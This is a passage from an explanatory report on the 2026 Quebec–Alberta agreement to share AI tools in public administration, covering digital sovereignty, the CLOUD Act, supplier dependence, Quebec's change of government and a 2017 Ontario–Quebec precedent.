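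The pilot could also test whether sharing code is worthwhile. One Quebec team would adapt Alberta's program while another used agents to build a new one from the same requirements and tests, and the provinces would compare the cost and the number of faults. Building a program twice would once have been too expensive for a pilot, but it should now be affordable if Alberta is right about its costs.

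## What does the agreement have to do with sovereignty?

Quebec and Alberta both have independence movements, and both governments run much of their administration on American technology. When the provinces signed the agreement, people discussed both issues as "sovereignty", but the two are separate. The agreement does very little to increase provincial autonomy, which is a province's freedom to act without the federal government. It could matter more for digital sovereignty, which is control over technology and data. Whether it strengthens or weakens that control depends on what the provinces decide to share.

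### The premiers' meeting

On June 3, 2026, six weeks before the signing, Alberta's premier, Danielle Smith, met Christine Fréchette, then premier of Quebec, in Quebec City. The two said they wanted to take inspiration from each other on gaining autonomy within Canada, according to a Canadian Press story, Narcity's *'Que-Berta'* (2026). Smith told journalists that Alberta often gets "a lot of wisdom" from bills before Quebec's legislature. She was watching those bills for ideas on asserting provincial jurisdiction, according to Global News' *Smith, Fréchette tout closer Alberta-Quebec ties on trade, autonomy* (2026).

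Smith had already announced a referendum for that autumn on whether Alberta should pursue a later vote on sovereignty. But much of what the premiers said in public was about trade. Smith called for more trade between the two provinces and said Alberta was keen to collaborate on an east–west energy corridor. Jean Boulet, who later co-signed the AI agreement, told business leaders that the two provinces could "count on each other" while the world was unstable.

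AI hardly came up at the meeting. The Canadian Press noted that both provinces were expanding their AI hubs, but neither news story mentions a plan to share government software. The meeting may have made the agreement easier to sign, but the idea can't have come from it, because officials had been discussing AI since 2022, long before Fréchette became premier.

### "Not wait for the federal government"

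In the Canadian Press story carried by CKOM, Vass Bednar, managing director of the Canadian Shield Institute, a Toronto think tank, called it significant that two provinces "deeply engaged in their own kind of sovereignty questions" had joined forces. Duranceau replied that the parallel had little to do with the agreement. The minister said the provinces share a desire to take the lead on issues that affect their people and "not wait for the federal government".

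Ottawa was working on much the same problems. In 2025 it launched an AI strategy for its own public service that included a central hub for AI projects. In Global News' *Federal government planning public registry for its new AI projects* (2025), Treasury Board official Kara Beckles explained that the government did not want five departments working on the same type of tool. The hub's first project was a machine translation system for low-risk documents. Quebec and Alberta could use a similar system to read each other's documents.

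The federal registry of AI projects followed on November 28, 2025, with more than 400 systems from 42 institutions, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). The registry records each system's purpose and whether the government built or bought it. In March 2026, the Government of Canada published its *Roadmap to Scale AI Projects in the Public Sector*, the English version of the guide whose measuring method would suit a joint pilot. The roadmap tells public servants to look for an existing tool they can reuse before starting a new one, and to identify anything that would prevent a tool from being used in another jurisdiction.

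Duranceau's reply is partly fair. Quebec ordered its own inventory 21 months before the federal one appeared. Federal departments also had few common tools to offer, as an official named Rochon acknowledged in GovInsider's *Canada tackles legacy while advancing a whole-of-government AI strategy*. Ottawa would not have modernised provincial software anyway, because provinces run their own administrations.

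Going ahead without Ottawa did little to assert either province's autonomy, because neither needs federal permission to share a training course with the other, and the agreement takes over no federal power. The Government of Alberta even presents the agreement as a product of the ministers' table, which includes the federal government.

### Bednar's criticism

Bednar's main objection, reported by The Canadian Press, was that the agreement lacks important discussions about digital sovereignty and building Canadian digital infrastructure. Bednar argued that governments hoping to save money with AI should instead consider what they could save by owning their email and video call systems. Bednar also criticised Canadian governments for using American technology, including AI, and urged them to invest in Canadian innovation.

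The published terms support the claim about the agreement. They do not mention digital sovereignty or jointly owned infrastructure, and Alberta's release lists the province's rollout of Copilot and Gemini among its achievements. The claim about savings is harder to assess because Bednar gave no figures in the interview. A public email system needs servers, security staff and technical support, and whether that costs less than Microsoft's licences depends a lot on how many governments share it.

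Bednar (2026), in *How sovereign is sovereign enough*, argues for "minimum viable sovereignty", in which Canada would secure enough capacity, ownership, choice and "exit power" that it isn't helpless when a foreign-controlled system fails or is turned against it. The paper rejects cutting Canada off behind a digital wall as prohibitively expensive. By that standard, a province may use an American tool as long as it could manage without it.

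### Storage, law and the cost of leaving

If a civil servant in Quebec City asks an American company's AI assistant to summarise a file, the text goes to a server that may well be in Canada. Federal departments, for example, are supposed to give priority to facilities in Canada for sensitive data, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*. Storing data in Canada makes the server subject to Canadian courts, but the American company that runs it can still be subject to American courts.

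The relevant American law, the CLOUD Act of 2018, confirms that US authorities can use legal process to make a company under US jurisdiction hand over data, wherever the company stores it. Balsillie Papers' *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* (2026) explains that this includes data on Canadian servers. In June 2025, the French Senate asked a senior Microsoft executive, under oath, to guarantee that the company would never pass French government data to US authorities without French authorisation. He said he could not, according to Balsillie Papers.

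The law firm Osler knows of no documented case in which a foreign government obtained a Canadian enterprise's data from a cloud service, and points out that the CLOUD Act does not give American authorities unrestricted access. That is somewhat reassuring, but Osler was writing about businesses. According to Balsillie Papers, US authorities can demand Canadian government data without notifying Canada's government, so some cases might never become public.

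Buying from a Canadian company reduces the risk but may not remove it, because a Canadian company that operates in the United States has to obey American law there. According to iNFOnews, a federal white paper concluded that Ottawa keeps full legal control only if it provides a service itself or uses suppliers that operate completely under Canadian jurisdiction.

Changing suppliers also costs money, because a ministry has to move its files, reconnect its other programs and retrain its staff. There seems to be no public estimate of what this would cost Quebec. The nearest figure is the $372 million it paid to transfer data to clouds owned by companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Le Journal de Montréal reported that sum, which also appears in BetaKit's *Québec has a new digital sovereignty plan. Will it work?*. Leaving those clouds could cost less, because Quebec has already sorted out its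 old data, or more, if its programs now rely on features that only those clouds offer.

Some governments have left anyway. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein moved 44,000 employee accounts from Microsoft to open-source software, and France plans to take 2.5 million civil servants off Microsoft Teams and Zoom by 2027. Joshua van Es, a corporate lawyer who runs a research platform on data sovereignty, describes both cases in the magazine Policy Options. They involve ordinary office software, like the email and video calls Bednar mentioned. A government replacing a leading AI model would have far fewer alternatives.

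### The case for commercial tools

The best argument for American tools is that they work and are available now. If an official uses a weaker assistant for the sake of sovereignty and it misreads a file, the applicant bears the consequences.

Van Es wants stricter rules on foreign software, but his data also show how hard it would be to do without it. Of more than 750 online software products that Canadian organisations use, only 17 per cent are Canadian-owned, and about two-thirds come from companies subject to the CLOUD Act. Nearly a quarter of the 30 main categories have no Canadian-owned product at all. These figures don't measure how widely people use each product, but a government that refused foreign software would have to build a great deal of software itself.

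For AI models, the gap is mostly about money. Research Money's *Push for sovereign AI in Canada masks the real issues* quotes a speaker who compared the funding in the federal AI strategy with a single $85 billion financing round by Anthropic, and could not see how federal money on that scale would "move the needle". Quebec and Alberta are in an even worse position because they have no joint budget.

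A government can also limit a supplier's power without replacing the supplier. Zhang (2025), head of policy at the Centre for Canadian Innovation and Competitiveness, argues that to be sovereign, Canada needs enforceable rules, access controlled by Canadians and "smart procurement", rather than its own cloud. In *From Sovereignty to Control*, Zhang (2026) adds that control over a system matters more for security than who owns it or where the servers are.

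Encryption is one of the safeguards Zhang has in mind. If a government encrypts its files and keeps the keys, the company storing the files has nothing readable to hand over. This works well for archives and backups but less well for an AI assistant, because the model normally has to read a document to summarise it, and the text is readable on the supplier's computers while it does so.

Quebec's position was close to Zhang's. In its July 2026 report on digital trends, the Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique wrote that ordinary uses can rely on commercial products, while critical uses need stronger guarantees. It added that digital sovereignty does not mean technological self-sufficiency. The ministry did not say which uses are critical, though paying social assistance presumably is and drafting a meeting agenda presumably is not.

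The distinction is sensible but hard to apply. Any one employee can do without Copilot for a week, but if 50,000 employees come to rely on it for reading, drafting and finding documents, losing it could slow down the whole government, even if no single use was critical. Ministries would have to review their total reliance on Copilot periodically, as well as each new use.

A Policy Options article (2026) proposes that, for the most important systems, governments judge suppliers by what they can do, such as meeting security requirements and letting customers take their data elsewhere, regardless of the suppliers' home country. If public safety required it, an agency could still use a tool that fell short, but the contract would have to include a way out.

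### Quebec's digital sovereignty plan

When Quebec signed with Alberta, it already had its own plan to reduce dependence on American technology giants and support local companies. According to BetaKit, Gilles Bélanger, then the minister, announced projects worth more than $1.4 billion for this purpose in February 2026.

The policy behind the announcement is the Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique's *Énoncé de politique de souveraineté numérique et d'approvisionnement en technologie de l'information* (2026). Its eight orientations include:

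- expanding the government's own cloud, so that sensitive data stays under Quebec law;
- creating data centres under Quebec jurisdiction;
- using more free software, meaning software that anyone may inspect, change and share;
- building custom programs where a packaged product would need too many changes;
- putting clauses on data control and technological autonomy into contracts with suppliers.

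The last orientation is to preserve major technology investments in Quebec, including foreign ones. The ministry promised that its measures would not harm large companies already operating there, which limits how much pressure it could put on the American ones.

The commitments are less firm than the price tag suggests. The ministry wrote much of the statement in the conditional and left the action plan for later. In *Énoncé de politique de souveraineté numérique et d'approvisionnement en technologie de l'information*, the memo that put the statement to cabinet, Bélanger (2025) explains that the government had considered binding rules for the whole state but feared that a hasty policy would be unsuitable. Adopting the statement required no money. At least one part moved ahead in May 2026, when Duranceau (2026), in *Projet de décret concernant l'autorisation de la phase d'exécution*, asked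 cabinet to let the ministry start building a shared platform for developing government software.

Jean-François Harvey of the Council of Canadian Innovators, a technology lobby group, welcomed the plan but told BetaKit that "the elephant in the room is the incoherence". He cited Quebec's contract with the American company Epic Systems for digital health records, a project with delays and cost overruns. The Parti Québécois, then in opposition and now in government, made a similar complaint in November 2025 about a contract with the American company Salesforce for a daycare registration portal that a Quebec company had previously hosted. The party also called for a digital sovereignty law.

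### Workshops with Cohere

On June 9, 2026, five weeks before the agreement with Alberta, Quebec signed a memorandum of understanding with Cohere, a Toronto company that makes language models. The memorandum provides for workshops and discussions on what AI can do in public administration and under what conditions. It involves no money and is not a contract, according to BetaKit's *Cohere signs exploratory AI agreement with Québec government*.

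Quebec chose Cohere partly because it is Canadian and has offices in Montreal, BNN Bloomberg reported. Duranceau said working with the company would help the government make choices consistent with its vision of digital sovereignty. In late May, Cohere had also announced research with Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, on improving how models handle the cultural context of Quebec French. This would be useful to a government that writes to its citizens in French.

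Quebec followed Ottawa, which had signed its own agreement with Cohere in August 2025. The move did not change which tools Quebec's employees use. Quebec had licences and a training programme for Copilot, and a series of workshops for Cohere.

If Quebec bought Cohere's models, it would still have to decide where to run them. The government would keep control of its files if it used its own servers, but if it used an American company's cloud, the CLOUD Act could still apply to that company, even though the models were Canadian. The test bench at Université Laval, which the university describes as "sovereign", would be a reasonable place to compare Cohere's models with American ones on real government tasks.

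### Meta's data centre in Alberta

On July 8, 2026, six days before the signing, the American company Meta announced its first Canadian data centre, in Sturgeon County near Edmonton. The Logic reported that the centre will be Meta's largest outside the United States. Premier Smith, whose government had spent years seeking such investments, appeared with Meta's executives, according to The Next Web's *Meta to build C$13 billion Alberta data centre, its first in Canada*.

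The Government of Alberta's *By the numbers* (2026) puts the investment at more than $13 billion, not counting the AI chips or the $4.6 billion gas power plant that other companies are building for the project. The province expects about 300 permanent jobs and around $250 million a year in royalties, taxes and fees. Construction should last through 2029.

Meta's data centre has no known connection to the agreement. The Canadian Press mentioned it in its story on the signing as an example of Alberta's enthusiasm for AI, and neither government has announced plans to run anything there. But it shows why a server's location is a poor measure of sovereignty. The building will be in Alberta and use Alberta gas, but it will belong to Meta, which is subject to American law.

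Alberta also plans more computing under Canadian control as part of the data centre strategy it announced in December 2024. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* says that federal operations rely on infrastructure Canada does not own. In it, the federal government promises a public supercomputer and more Canadian-controlled data centres, while continuing to welcome foreign ones that benefit Canadians. The provinces can trade courses and code without federal help, but "not waiting" for Ottawa could be a mistake for computing, because building it on this scale costs billions and Ottawa has already committed more than $2 billion.

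### Would sharing spread the dependence?

Both provinces used Microsoft products and American AI models before they signed, so the agreement did not create their dependence on American technology. What the provinces share determines whether it makes that dependence worse. A useful test is to ask what would happen if an American supplier withdrew.

| What one province gives the other | If the American supplier withdrew |
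|---|---|
| A course on using Copilot | Much of the course would be useless |
| An ordinary program that AI agents wrote | It would keep running, but repairs might be slower |
| A program that sends each request to an American model | It would stop until the ministry connected another model |
| An assistant that runs an open model on government computers | It would keep running |

The Copilot courses are among the easiest things to share, but they are also the most likely to deepen the dependence, because every employee who builds habits around one product makes it a little more expensive to replace. Trainers could limit this by teaching skills that work with any assistant, such as checking an answer against its source, and covering Copilot's menus in a separate lesson.

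Code that American models wrote is much less of a problem than it may sound, because once an agent has finished a program, the government has the source code and can run it without the agent. Bélanger's memo to cabinet describes AI as a way to build custom software faster and support Quebec's technological autonomy. For instance, a province could use an American model to replace an American records system, then have another model or a human programmer make any later changes.

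The agreement could help digital sovereignty most if the provinces shared tools like Albert, the Alberta assistant that sends sensitive tasks to a government-run computing cluster. Quebec would still need its own computers and a model it had the right to run on them, and the agreement's published terms include no funding for either.

Quebec has some experience of sharing software that governments control. In November 2024, its ministry became a partner in the Nordic institute that maintains X-Road, a free program for exchanging data between separate systems. The other partners are Estonia, Finland, Iceland and Ukraine. According to the cabinet memo, this gives Quebec access to a "sovereign" technology. Unlike the agreement with Alberta, this arrangement includes an organisation whose job is to maintain the software.

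The provinces could also bargain together. They have about a third of Canada's population, and the federal roadmap suggests joint procurement for tools that several organisations will use. There is no sign that the steering committee will buy anything, and even combined, the two governments are a small customer for Microsoft. They would probably have more success asking for better terms than lower prices. Both could insist on the right to export their data in a common format, on long notice before a supplier withdraws a model, and on disclosure of a supplier's parent company, which van Es recommends. They could start by comparing their existing contracts, as far as the confidentiality clauses allow.

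For now, the agreement is more likely to spread the dependence slightly than to reduce it, because the Copilot training is ready to share but no common public alternative is. The committee could make a reduction more likely with little effort by requiring any shared AI tool to work with models from at least two suppliers. Before adopting a tool, the receiving province would switch to the second model for a week and count the errors. If the results were much worse, the ministry would at least know how much it relied on the first supplier before signing a contract.

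## Who carries out the agreement since Quebec changed government?

Responsibility for Quebec's side of the agreement has passed to the Treasury Board. Duranceau and Boulet, who signed for Quebec on July 14, 2026, left cabinet within 100 days, and by early November the MCN's staff had moved as well. Neither province appears to have announced who sits on the steering committee, so it is unclear whether Quebec had filled its two seats before the government changed, or has replaced anyone since.

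### A new cabinet

Global News reported that the Parti Québécois, which wants Quebec to become independent, won 59 seats in the October 5 election, five short of a majority. The cabinet of the new premier, Paul St-Pierre Plamondon, took office on October 21.

Anne Nguyen became minister delegate for artificial intelligence and digital matters, which means she looks after part of the portfolio of a more senior minister, Treasury Board president Alain Therrien. Nguyen is a Harvard graduate and a newly elected member of the legislature. The premier had praised her knowledge of AI during the campaign, according to CIME's *Anne Nguyen hérite de 2 ministères* (2026). She is also the minister responsible for the Laurentides, a region north of Montreal.

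The senior civil servants changed at the same time. The Secrétariat aux emplois supérieurs' *Nominations du Conseil des ministres* (2026), the official list of appointments, lists Julie Blackburn as the new secretary of the Treasury Board, its highest official, responsible for AI and digital matters. Anne Racine takes charge of Canadian intergovernmental affairs in the premier's department. Blackburn had been deputy minister of family and Racine deputy minister of natural resources and forests, so both presumably had to learn about the agreement from others.

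The committee would presumably report to Nguyen, with Blackburn's staff doing the work, but nobody appears to have confirmed this. The change in leadership is also smaller than it looks, because Duranceau was both president of the Treasury Board and minister for the MCN, and so already oversaw both spending and digital policy.

### Where the ministry went

Boudreau reported the dismantling of the MCN on November 2, as part of a wider government reorganisation. The ministry had more than 2,000 permanent and temporary employees, all of whom now come under Therrien, according to *Le Québec envoie-t-il un signal de vulnérabilité aux pirates du monde entier* (2026), from the Quebec radio station 95.7 KYK. Therrien's office confirmed the change was already in effect but said it also required an amendment to the law.

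The legislature had created the ministry through Bill 6, which took effect on January 1, 2022. The Gouvernement du Québec's *Le ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique verra le jour* (2021) reports that the minister at the time was counting on the expertise of teams from the Treasury Board's secretariat and the government's technology agency. The reorganisation therefore returns some of the work to its earlier home.

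A cabinet can usually move duties from one minister to another by order, but only a law can abolish a ministry created by law. With 59 seats, the government needs other parties to support the bill or abstain. Until it passes, the MCN probably still exists legally, without staff of its own.

Gilles Bélanger, who led the ministry before Duranceau, and some of its former managers have criticised the decision. Bélanger thinks the government will use it to cut jobs. He is defending his old ministry, but job cuts would affect the agreement, which has no budget and relies entirely on employees' time. A manager who loses three of 20 employees will keep existing systems running before sending anyone to meet with Alberta.

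The reorganisation could also help. The new cabinet made one senior official, Nicolas Paradis, responsible for government efficiency, and he might see borrowing a finished tool as a way to save money. The people who approve spending and the people who know the software now work for the same organisation, which could make it easier to find money to adapt an Alberta program.

The test bench for AI in public services is more secure than the agreement because the government promised it funding. Christian Gagné, who directs the institute that will help run the test bench, told Université Laval (2026) that part of the project's value is the collective capacity it will build. If the payments stopped, the university could point to a specific promise, whereas Alberta has no equivalent claim if Quebec's officials stop responding.

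### What the new government has said

Neither Nguyen nor the Parti Québécois appears to have commented publicly on the agreement. The party's election platform gives only indirect hints about its priorities. According to Hackfest's *Élection québécoise 2026* (2026), a comparison of the parties' promises by a Quebec cybersecurity group, the party proposed an agency called Cyberdéfense Québec to protect critical infrastructure, and more resources for the province's privacy commission. The proposal for the agency had no budget or timetable. Hackfest noted that the MCN and a provincial cybersecurity centre already existed, and that the party had not explained what the agency would add.

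If the government creates the agency, the agency might take over the vulnerability finder that Duranceau suggested sharing, and Alberta would have to deal with yet another organisation to get the tool. A privacy commission with more staff could more quickly examine joint pilots that use personal information.

The party called for a digital sovereignty law while in opposition, so it may care more about tools that governments can run on their own computers than about exchanging Copilot courses. This is only a guess, based on what the party said before it was responsible for running government systems. Its goal of independence doesn't obviously conflict with the agreement, because the agreement lets Quebec deal with Alberta without going through Ottawa.

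### Is the agreement still in force?

The agreement almost certainly remains in place. A new government normally inherits the old one's agreements because ministers sign on behalf of the government. None of the published terms ends the agreement after an election or the closure of a ministry. Even if it is only a statement of intentions, it remains in place, although the ministers who stated those intentions have left.

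If Quebec gave its 60 days' notice on December 5, 2026, the agreement would end on February 3, 2027. The published terms do not require a public announcement, so outsiders might not find out for some time. They also do not specify which minister would sign the notice. Therrien would most likely sign it, perhaps with whoever now handles Canadian relations, since two ministers signed for Quebec in July.

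Leaving the agreement would stop future exchanges but undo few past ones. Quebec could keep using the Velocity code under its MIT licence, and employees who had taken Alberta's courses would keep the skills they had learned.

The new government has little reason to formally leave the agreement, which costs nothing if Quebec ignores it. The agreement is more likely to lapse through neglect. Quebec's committee members might move to other jobs during the reorganisation, and their new managers might not replace them. The committee could not then agree on a work plan. The ministers would receive no progress report, and those in Quebec might not notice, since none of them signed the agreement.

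An agreement in this state would still be in force, and its terms require so little that Quebec could revive it in an afternoon by naming two people.

Joint pilots could need more attention from ministers, because a pilot that required its own written agreement might need the same approvals under Quebec law as the main agreement, unless the cabinet exempted it. In the Gouvernement du Québec's *Décret 959-2019* (2019), the cabinet approved a memorandum with the federal government about the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an international initiative, and exempted a follow-up administrative arrangement from the usual rule.

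It is not publicly known whether the previous cabinet included a similar exemption for the agreement with Alberta. If it did, officials might be able to set up a pilot themselves. Otherwise, each pilot might have to compete for a place on the new cabinet's agenda.

### Alberta's side

In Alberta, Glubish was still minister on September 11, according to the provincial government's *Fueling the future of AI in Alberta* (2026), which describes the minister's trip to San Francisco, Silicon Valley and Seattle from August 10 to 14. Glubish went mainly to attract investment in data centres, but also to look for partners on the responsible use of AI. Quebec is one of several partners competing for the ministry's time.

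Alberta's autumn referendum on whether to pursue a later vote on sovereignty does not directly affect the agreement, because neither result would by itself change Alberta's status as a province or replace its government. Independence would raise questions about all of Alberta's agreements with other provinces, and this one would be among the least urgent to settle.

Alberta also has to hold a general election before the agreement expires in July 2031, so both governments that signed it could be out of office by then.

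### Has anyone started the work?

News coverage of the agreement seems to stop in July 2026. Neither government appears to have announced a committee member, a meeting, a work plan, a joint pilot or any code shared under the agreement.

Timing explains some of this. Quebec's election campaign had begun by the end of August, so the committee had about six weeks of midsummer to start work before Quebec's ministers turned to campaigning. The new cabinet took office in late October and began to dismantle the ministry. Even enthusiastic officials might have little to report by early December.

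The lack of announcements is also only weak evidence that nothing has happened. A civil servant can send a colleague a training manual without announcing it, and Quebec's note on its failed AI pilots took almost 20 months to become public.

Quebec may not have chosen its committee members before the election. On the day of the signing, the Government of Alberta wrote that the committee "will include" two representatives from each province, which suggests that some or all of them had not yet been named. Jonathan Kelly was one plausible candidate, judging by job title. Le Journal de Joliette identified Kelly in August as the MCN's assistant deputy minister for partnerships and AI. But no public account seems to connect Kelly with the committee, and it is unclear whether the post survived the reorganisation.

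The quickest way to find out would be an access-to-information request to the Treasury Board's secretariat for the members' names, any meeting dates and the work plan. Quebec can withhold some documents about its relations with other governments, so a refusal would not reveal much. If the secretariat replied that no such documents existed, that would be fairly good evidence that the committee had not started, especially if Alberta gave the same answer.

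### The Ontario–Quebec memorandum of 2017

Quebec had signed a memorandum on AI with Ontario before. Premiers Philippe Couillard of Quebec and Kathleen Wynne of Ontario announced it on September 22, 2017, at a joint meeting of their cabinets in Quebec City. Both lost office in 2018, after Wynne's party lost the Ontario election in June and Couillard's lost the Quebec election in October.

The Gouvernement du Québec's *Québec and Ontario Working Together to Fuel Innovation and Growth* (2017) describes a plan to help researchers and companies more than civil servants. The provinces wanted to work together to do research, attract talent, train workers and help businesses grow. They would support technologies such as autonomous vehicles, speech recognition, fraud detection and medical imaging.

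Henderson (2017), in *Ontario and Quebec boost cooperation on artificial intelligence & 5G technologies*, listed more specific actions that the memorandum was expected to lead to:

- an AI curriculum;
- a study of labour needs, including immigration and workers' mobility;
- sharing of best practices;
- work on how AI affects the delivery of services;
- support for bringing new AI technologies to market;
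- discussions with industry about ethics, regulation and social effects.

Two of these, best practices and service delivery, overlap with the Quebec–Alberta agreement. A curriculum and a labour study would also have been easy to check by asking for a copy.

| | Ontario–Quebec, 2017 | Quebec–Alberta, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | AI research, skills and business | AI in public administration |
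| Body in charge, according to the announcement | None named | Steering committee of four |
| Time until the first change of government | About nine months | About three months |
| Results that can be traced to it | None publicly established | None publicly established |

It is unclear whether the 2017 memorandum produced anything. AI grew in both provinces afterwards, but that is poor evidence of the memorandum's effect, because other funding was already on the way. Quebec had set aside $100 million over five years for an AI cluster, and Ontario was investing $50 million in the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto. Most of the money from the federal government's $125 million strategy was also going to the two provinces.

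The provinces' other joint projects were easier to check than the AI memorandum's broader aims, such as strengthening the provinces' competitive advantage. In the same 2017 announcement, they said they expected a 2016 electricity agreement to reduce costs for Ontario consumers by about $70 million over its term. They had also approved a process for notifying each other of environmental spills. Someone could later compare the electricity savings with the forecast, or check whether Ontario had reported a spill.

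The loss of both premiers may have ended the work, or the memorandum may have been too vague to produce much under any government. Because either explanation fits the 2017 case, it is weak evidence of how a change of government affects such an agreement. The steering committee gives the 2026 agreement a better chance of surviving if the new government appoints Quebec's members or keeps the ones it inherited. Software would also leave clearer evidence than a promise to cooperate on research, because an Alberta tool running in a Quebec ministry would have users, a maintenance team and, if the ministry follows the rules, an entry in the province's AI inventory.
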